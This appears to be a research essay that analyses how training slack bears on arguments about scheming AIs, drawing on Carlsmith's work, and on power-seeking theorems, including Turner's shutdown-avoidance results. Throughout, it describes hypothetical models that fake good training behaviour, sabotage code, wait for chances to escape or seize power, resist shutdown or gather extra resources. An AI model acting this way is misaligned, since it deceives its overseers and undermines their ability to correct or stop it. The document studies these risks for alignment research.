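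The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of a counting argument. If we draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, we will probably get an X, unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. For scheming, the disagreement is mostly about whether training provides such a reason. Reward can provide one only if the difference in reward between scheming and other motivations is large enough for training to select on. With more slack, the outcome therefore depends more on the model's existing habits and the network's inductive biases.

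Those habits matter because training strengthens only the motivations that drive some episodes, and a count of possible goals doesn't show which ones do. Having many goals could put schemers at a disadvantage. Suppose a model fails 90% of the time and acts as a task-doer 4% of the time. In the remaining 6%, it schemes for one of ten different goals, each with a share of 0.6%. Success earns the same reward in every case. Scheming is more common than task-doing overall, but task-doing is more common than scheming for any single goal. If the ten goals are separate options, the ordinary softmax gradient raises task-doing to about 91% by the time failures have fallen to 1%, with about 8% left for all the schemers combined.

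If the ten goals work through one habit, such as thinking that a good score will bring power later, training strengthens that habit as a single option with a share of 6%, and scheming ends up above 90% instead. So a variety of goals helps the argument only to the extent that the goals share the same reasoning. They plausibly do, because the plan is much the same whether the schemer wants paperclips or staples, but nobody has measured how much they share.

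### Simpler goals

The simplicity argument is that training can select a schemer with a very simple goal, because a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. A task-doer, however, has to want what the developers reward, which might be as complicated as being helpful, honest and harmless.

But a schemer needs a concept of honesty too, so Carlsmith thinks the extra complexity of using a concept as a goal is what matters. He imagines the model's concepts as entries in a database, with a goal that simply points to one of them. Suppose there are $2^{50}$ entries, or about a quadrillion. Then 50 bits can pick out any of them. If each bit takes one parameter, pointing to a complicated goal takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest one, which is one twenty-billionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

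A saving that small could affect the reward only in a run with practically no slack, so the argument has to rely on training favouring simple goals regardless of reward, as in the Bayesian calculation. But Carlsmith points out that if "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a strong enough preference for simplicity would produce a model that wants hydrogen, even if its training was entirely about gold coins. He is sceptical of such predictions. The extra reasoning a schemer needs may also take parameters, which would reduce the saving or reverse it.

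### Extra reasoning and its cost

A schemer has to decide that scoring well serves its goals and keep checking whether it is time to escape or seize power. The speed argument is that this reasoning uses resources that another model could devote to the task.

Carlsmith's figure of 0.1% of a schemer's computation covers only the decision to score well. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can carry out fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and supposes that the decision takes ten of them. He calls this a hazy calculation, and the figure could easily be too high. The network might do the strategic reasoning in parallel with the task, or a model with a memory might decide once and store the conclusion. But storing the conclusion could undermine the scheming. He suggests that once "do well in training" is a fixed habit, SGD might keep the habit and remove the goal that led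 to it.

Checking for opportunities probably takes more work, at least for a model that isn't far more capable than its overseers. Carlsmith compares it to planning a coup in a surveillance state where the police constantly set traps and control much of what people can find out. Checking more often makes a schemer less likely to miss its chance but worse at its tasks.

A schemer needs even more extra reasoning if it tries to undermine its developers before it escapes, for instance by hiding flaws in the code it writes. A saboteur on the Manhattan Project had to do damage and cover it up, in addition to the ordinary work that a spy could do while pretending to be loyal. Deliberately doing badly on a task that the developers can check also directly reduces the schemer's reward. The speed argument is therefore strongest against the schemers that do the most harm during training.

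Suppose that a schemer devotes 1% of a fixed reasoning budget to strategy and therefore earns 0.002 less reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, than its only rival, a task-doer. Suppose also that the model passes the tasks about 70% of the time. The next table shows how many episodes a run needs for this gap to reach twice the noise, and how the schemer's share changes on average over 10,400 updates at a learning rate of 0.1. Those updates correspond to R1-Zero's run of 5.3 million episodes.

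| Schemer's starting share | Episodes for the gap to stand out | Final share, natural policy gradient | Final share, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 840,000 | 11% | 28% |
| 10% | 2.3 million | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| 1% | 21 million | 0.13% | 0.96% |

A run of that size could detect the reward gap if the schemer controlled at least a tenth of the episodes. Reducing the schemer's share is harder, because under the ordinary gradient a schemer that starts with 1% of episodes loses almost none of them. A penalty for moving away from a fixed starting model could prevent training from removing the schemer, because at a penalty weight of 0.04, a reward gap of 0.002 can shift the odds by only about 5%.

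Noise would be a much smaller problem on easy tasks. If the task-doer always passes and the schemer fails two tasks in 1,000 because it runs out of time, the gap stands out from the noise after about 4,000 episodes, with each driving half of them. But training's average push against the schemer is no stronger than before, so the schemer's share falls just as slowly.

Carlsmith's estimate uses a figure of 0.1% of the budget. If the loss shrank in proportion, it would be about 0.02 points per 100 at that level. Even with equal shares, detecting the gap would take 84 million episodes, or about 16 training runs the size of R1-Zero's.

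Developers could deliberately make scheming hurt a model's performance more. Carlsmith suggests putting models under time pressure, making them plan in writing that people can read, and setting traps that take more thought to recognise. If these measures raised the schemer's loss to 2 points per 100, its share would fall from 50% to about 3% under the ordinary gradient, but a schemer that started at 1% would still have a share of about 0.7%. The measures might also make the model worse at its work, which would limit how far developers were willing to go.

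Carlsmith makes a related argument that applies however long the schemer thinks. He imagines two people who stack bricks in the desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, while the other wants the money at the end so that he can make paperclips. Carlsmith would bet on the one who loves it, because he probably has better instincts for the work. Similarly, a model whose habits all concern the task might outperform one that does the task for some distant purpose. But many people who work only for the money are very good at their jobs, and Carlsmith considers the argument speculative and gives it little weight.

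### Slack on both sides

Slack weakens the nearest-goal argument because training may not push a model to get the last bit of reward that scheming would bring. It weakens the speed argument for the same reason, since training may not remove a schemer that scores slightly worse. In the worked example, if scheming gained 0.2 points per 100 instead of losing them, a schemer that started at 1% would reach 7.5% under the natural policy gradient and only 1.04% under the ordinary one. Anyone who dismisses that gain as too small to matter must also dismiss a loss of the same size.

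| Argument | Direction | Dependence on slack | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long-term goal arises by chance | For scheming | None if the goal costs no reward in training, some if it does | Evidence that ordinary training often produces such goals |
| Scheming is the nearest max-reward goal | For scheming | Works best when training acts on the missing reward but not on the cost of scheming | A series of small changes toward scheming that each raise reward |
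| Many goals lead to scheming | For scheming | Needs any difference in score to be too small for training to act on | Evidence that different long-term goals lead models to the same reasoning about their score |
| Schemers can have simpler goals | For scheming | Needs almost no slack if simplicity only helps through reward | A measured preference for simple goals in large language models |
| Scheming takes extra reasoning | Against scheming | Needs little slack, unless the cost is large | A measured loss of reward when models think about strategy on a tight budget |
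| Schemers lack direct interest in the task | Against scheming | Needs little slack, unless the difference in skill is large | Equally capable models that do worse when they work toward a distant goal |

In November 2023, Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* put the probability of scheming at about 25%. The estimate was for a goal-directed, situationally aware model, somewhat above human level, that developers had trained with the usual methods of the time on varied, long-horizon, real-world tasks. It would count as a schemer if it performed well in training in substantial part because it sought power for itself or other AIs. Carlsmith said the number was a gut estimate, made without a quantitative model.

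Slack can move an estimate like this in either direction. If the small differences in score are lost in the noise, Carlsmith says, the estimate depends on the prior one started with. For him, that leaves mainly the hazy counting argument, which he calls a move toward agnosticism. For someone who thinks pretraining mostly gives models ordinary human motives, it could leave a much lower probability of scheming.

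*Scheming AIs* is more optimistic about preventing scheming when training has little slack, because training is then more likely to select against schemers for their extra reasoning. It is more worried about runs in which a schemer appears early and becomes locked in, even though training would eventually have favored a different motivation. This seems right for a schemer that often thinks about its plans. But a schemer that does its tasks by habit and considers its plans only when an unusual opportunity comes up might lose so little reward that even a very long run would not remove it.

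## What slack costs the argument for power-seeking

A schemer seeks power to carry out plans it hides from its developers, but a broader argument for power-seeking doesn't depend on deception. An agent will usually get more of whatever it wants by staying switched on and controlling more resources, so agents with very different goals should tend to do both. Researchers call this claim instrumental convergence. Several theorems support versions of it, and slack weakens some of them much more than others.

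### Most reward functions favour keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) prove a theorem about optimal policies, meaning those that earn the most reward possible. They keep the environment fixed and vary the reward for each state. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.

In one example, a ghost to the left of Pac-Man will kill him and end the game, while going right keeps thousands of other situations within reach. If the game-over screen has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of a state on the right makes going right optimal. Swaps like this pair every reward function that favours death with its own counterpart that favours survival. So among all the ways of shuffling the same rewards between states, at least as many favour survival as death.

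The majority can be large. If an agent can end up in shutdown or in any of nine other states, all with different rewards, each state is best in a tenth of the shuffles. Avoiding shutdown is therefore best in nine-tenths of the shuffles.

The shutdown result assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time. An agent that cares only about the next step has no general reason to keep its options open.

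Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as the average, over many possible reward functions $R$, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the best total discounted reward available from $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent can't control. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

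Optimal policies don't always seek power in this sense. In a small environment that Turner and colleagues constructed, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3. The second action is still optimal for twice as many reward functions, because the first is usually a detour.

### From the best policy to a trained one

The theorem is an endpoint claim because it describes the best policy for each reward function, whether or not any training run would find it. Turner and colleagues themselves caution that learned policies are rarely optimal.

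To see what slack does to the result, suppose an agent can end up in shutdown or in one of two other states, with random rewards between 0 and 1. Training selects survival if the better of the two other states beats shutdown by more than the smallest gap it can act on:

| Smallest gap training can act on | Selects survival | Selects shutdown | Leaves the choice open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
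| 0.01 | 66% | 32% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 24% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 4% | 75% |

Moderate slack weakens the argument only slightly when the rewards differ this much. But the theorem applies equally to rewards that all lie between 0.99 and 1. If training can only select on reward differences of at least 0.1, the choice would then depend on the model's existing habits.

Unexplored options are a separate problem for the argument. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where going left leads to two end states that are easy to find. Going right leads to three, but two of those can each be reached only by one exact action out of an astronomically large number. An optimal agent has more power on the right, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly find only one of the states there, so in practice it has more options on the left.

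The theorem also counts every shuffle of the rewards equally, whereas developers try to choose a reward function that leads to good behaviour. And even if they choose badly, the goals the model learns may not match what the reward function rewards.

Turner and colleagues had warned that the paper doesn't prove superintelligent AI would seek power, but some readers took it as formal proof of a central argument for AI risk. Early on, a critic told Turner that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided, because the best policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex. Turner defended optimal policies as a simplification, like treating a cow as a sphere and then adding the details that matter. He later wrote that the critic had been right and that ignoring the point had made his work much less useful.

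Turner (2024) is harsher still in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. He says that thinking of AIs as reward maximisers led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems, and calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". The criticism is fair when the theorems are used to forecast what training produces, but it doesn't make them false. Turner still thinks the work is informative about agents that plan with goals of their own.

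### Decision rules that aren't optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the tendency to seek power doesn't require optimality. In their simplest example, Pac-Man can die to the ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes.

The next table shows the probability that Pac-Man survives under three decision rules. An optimiser picks the outcome with the highest utility. A satisficer picks at random among all outcomes with utility above a threshold, here 3. The exponential rule samples an outcome from a softmax, with the utilities as logits.

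| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Optimiser | Satisficer | Exponential rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | over 0.999 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 | over 0.999 |

The optimiser and the exponential rule favour survival in four of the six orders. The satisficer favours it in two and is indifferent in the other four. Averaged over the six orders, Pac-Man survives two-thirds of the time under every rule, because two of the three outcomes require survival and none of the rules depends on how the outcomes are labelled. An agent that always picks the outcome with the lowest utility also survives two-thirds of the time on average.

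Changing the utilities can redirect each of these rules, a property that Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability. If every setting of the utilities that leads to death can be permuted in $n$ ways that lead to survival, and no two of the resulting settings coincide, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to survival as to death. Here $n$ is 2, because death's utility can be swapped with the cherry's or the apple's. A rule that always chooses the ghost isn't retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

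The agent therefore doesn't need the best policy, and may even choose an outcome at random, but it has to be competent enough to bring that outcome about. In Pac-Man, an agent that presses random buttons soon gets eaten. Turner and Tadepalli compare choosing an outcome at random to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random.

We can apply the result to training by treating the whole training process as the decision rule and the reward function as the setting. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player collects treasure from many rooms. DQN, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the reward for treasure in other rooms has no effect. An algorithm that explores better can reach a sword three rooms away. If it stays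 in the first room because a key there earns more than the sword, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, and that advanced agents will therefore tend to seek power.

Slack makes training less retargetable. Suppose a language model accepts shutdown 999 times in 1,000 because it has learned to imitate cooperative characters, and the rewards for accepting and resisting differ by 0.01. As in the earlier example of a rare option, a KL penalty of weight 0.04 would keep the model's behaviour almost unchanged, even if the two rewards were swapped. If the weight were 0.001 instead, or the difference were 1, the rewards would determine what the model does.

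The 2022 theorem no longer requires an optimal policy, but it still assumes that training responds to changes in reward. This assumption is reasonable when rewards differ a lot and the model tries the relevant options, but poor when training has to overcome a strong habit with only a small difference in reward.

### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that the agent learns a goal, which they represent as the agent's own reward function. They consider only goals that are compatible with training, meaning that the agent's actions in training were the best ones for achieving them. The agent that learned to run right instead of seeking the coin had a compatible goal, because running right always reached the coin during training.

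The agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Suppose it has a goal that is compatible with training and makes shutdown the best choice. If we swap the values of shutdown and a state the agent can keep revisiting, carrying on becomes better, because the agent receives the higher value repeatedly. The swap only changes values outside the training data, so the new goal is still compatible. If there are $n$ such states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% when there are nine states.

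The number of states that count depends on how patient the agent is. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a state where the agent can stay forever counts if it is at most 22 steps away. With a factor of 0.5, it has to be one step away. The proof also assumes that no state has a negative value. If the agent's goal gave each extra step a negative value, the agent could prefer to shut down just to avoid more steps.

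Krakovna and Kramar assume optimal behaviour in training, but their conclusion holds without that assumption. Suppose training accepts any goal whose pursuit earns within 0.1 of the maximum reward. This lets in more goals, but swapping the values a goal assigns outside the training data still doesn't affect its training score, so the same fraction of goals favours avoiding shutdown. The argument still requires the agent to choose well in the new situation, by the standards of its own goal.

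The argument's weak point is the assumption that training picks a compatible goal uniformly at random. As with the counting argument for scheming, the number of goals matters much less if some are easier for a network to learn. In the example with nine states, if each goal favouring shutdown were 100 times as likely as each goal against it, the probability of avoiding shutdown would fall from 90% to about 8%. Reducing the slack wouldn't change this, since all these goals earn the same reward in training.

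The proof also requires that no state the agent can reach from the new situation appeared in training. Developers could include shutdown in training and reward the agent for accepting it, which would rule out some of the goals that lead it to resist. The theorem would still apply if a real shutdown looked completely different to the agent from the shutdowns in training.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly argues that the result replaces the idealisation of optimality with another idealisation, compatibility with training. It treats as open whether today's leading AI systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

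### When resources raise reward a little

The marginal version of the argument doesn't need any of these theorems. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) claims that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. Its example is a schemer, whose goals lead it to behave well and earn high reward, which strengthens those goals. Training could also reinforce such goals more directly, if gathering resources raised the reward.

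Suppose a coding assistant sometimes asks for more computing time or wider access to files, even when the task doesn't obviously require them. If this habit drives 10% of its episodes, carries over between tasks and earns 0.01 more reward on average, it would reach half of all episodes in about 220 units of time under the natural policy gradient and 660 under the ordinary one. R1-Zero's run, at about 1,040 units, would be long enough for either. The difference in reward is also large enough to stand out from the noise in a run of that size. The habit can spread even if training never finds the best policy, because the model already samples the behaviour and already earns more reward for it.

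But gathering resources takes time. If wider access raises reward by 0.1 on the fifth of tasks that need it, and unnecessary requests lower it by 0.02 on the rest, the average advantage is only 0.004. A capable model could do better by asking for access only when a task requires it. And if the assistant loses everything it acquires at the end of the episode, reward can't directly favour resources that would be useful only later. Training would then strengthen a habit of getting what the task requires, which is much narrower than wanting power in general.

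Training could also reward resisting shutdown by accident. Suppose that in one episode out of 1,000, a user tells the assistant to stop before it has finished, and the grader gives finished work a 1 and unfinished work a 0. If the assistant initially ignores the instruction 1% of the time, a run like R1-Zero's would raise this to about 2.8% under the natural policy gradient and barely change it under the ordinary one. If users interrupted one episode out of 50, the assistant would end up ignoring them almost every time under the natural policy gradient, while the ordinary one would need about 2,700 units just to raise the rate to 50%. Developers could remove this pressure by giving full marks for stopping when told to.

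Even a strong habit of this kind might not amount to the power-seeking that worries people most. Pac-Man, for example, avoids the ghost without taking over anything. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a version of instrumental convergence strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. The 2021 paper leaves the same gap, since Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when an agent seeking power takes power away from others.

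*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favourable to instrumental convergence and argues that it contains an important element of truth. But the paper suggests that the idea predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Ordinary training tasks offer no such chance, so the marginal version is better evidence about small acquisitions of power than about a takeover.

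*The Veto Variable* lists small grid worlds as the reinforcement learning environments where researchers have measured power-seeking. To test the marginal version in a language model, researchers could give the same model identical tasks with and without a chance to gain extra resources, and measure how often it takes the chance and how much reward it gains. They could then train one copy on tasks where the resources help and another on tasks where they make no difference, and offer both copies resources that are useless for the current task. If only the first copy had become more likely to take them, training would have taught it something broader than getting what it needs.
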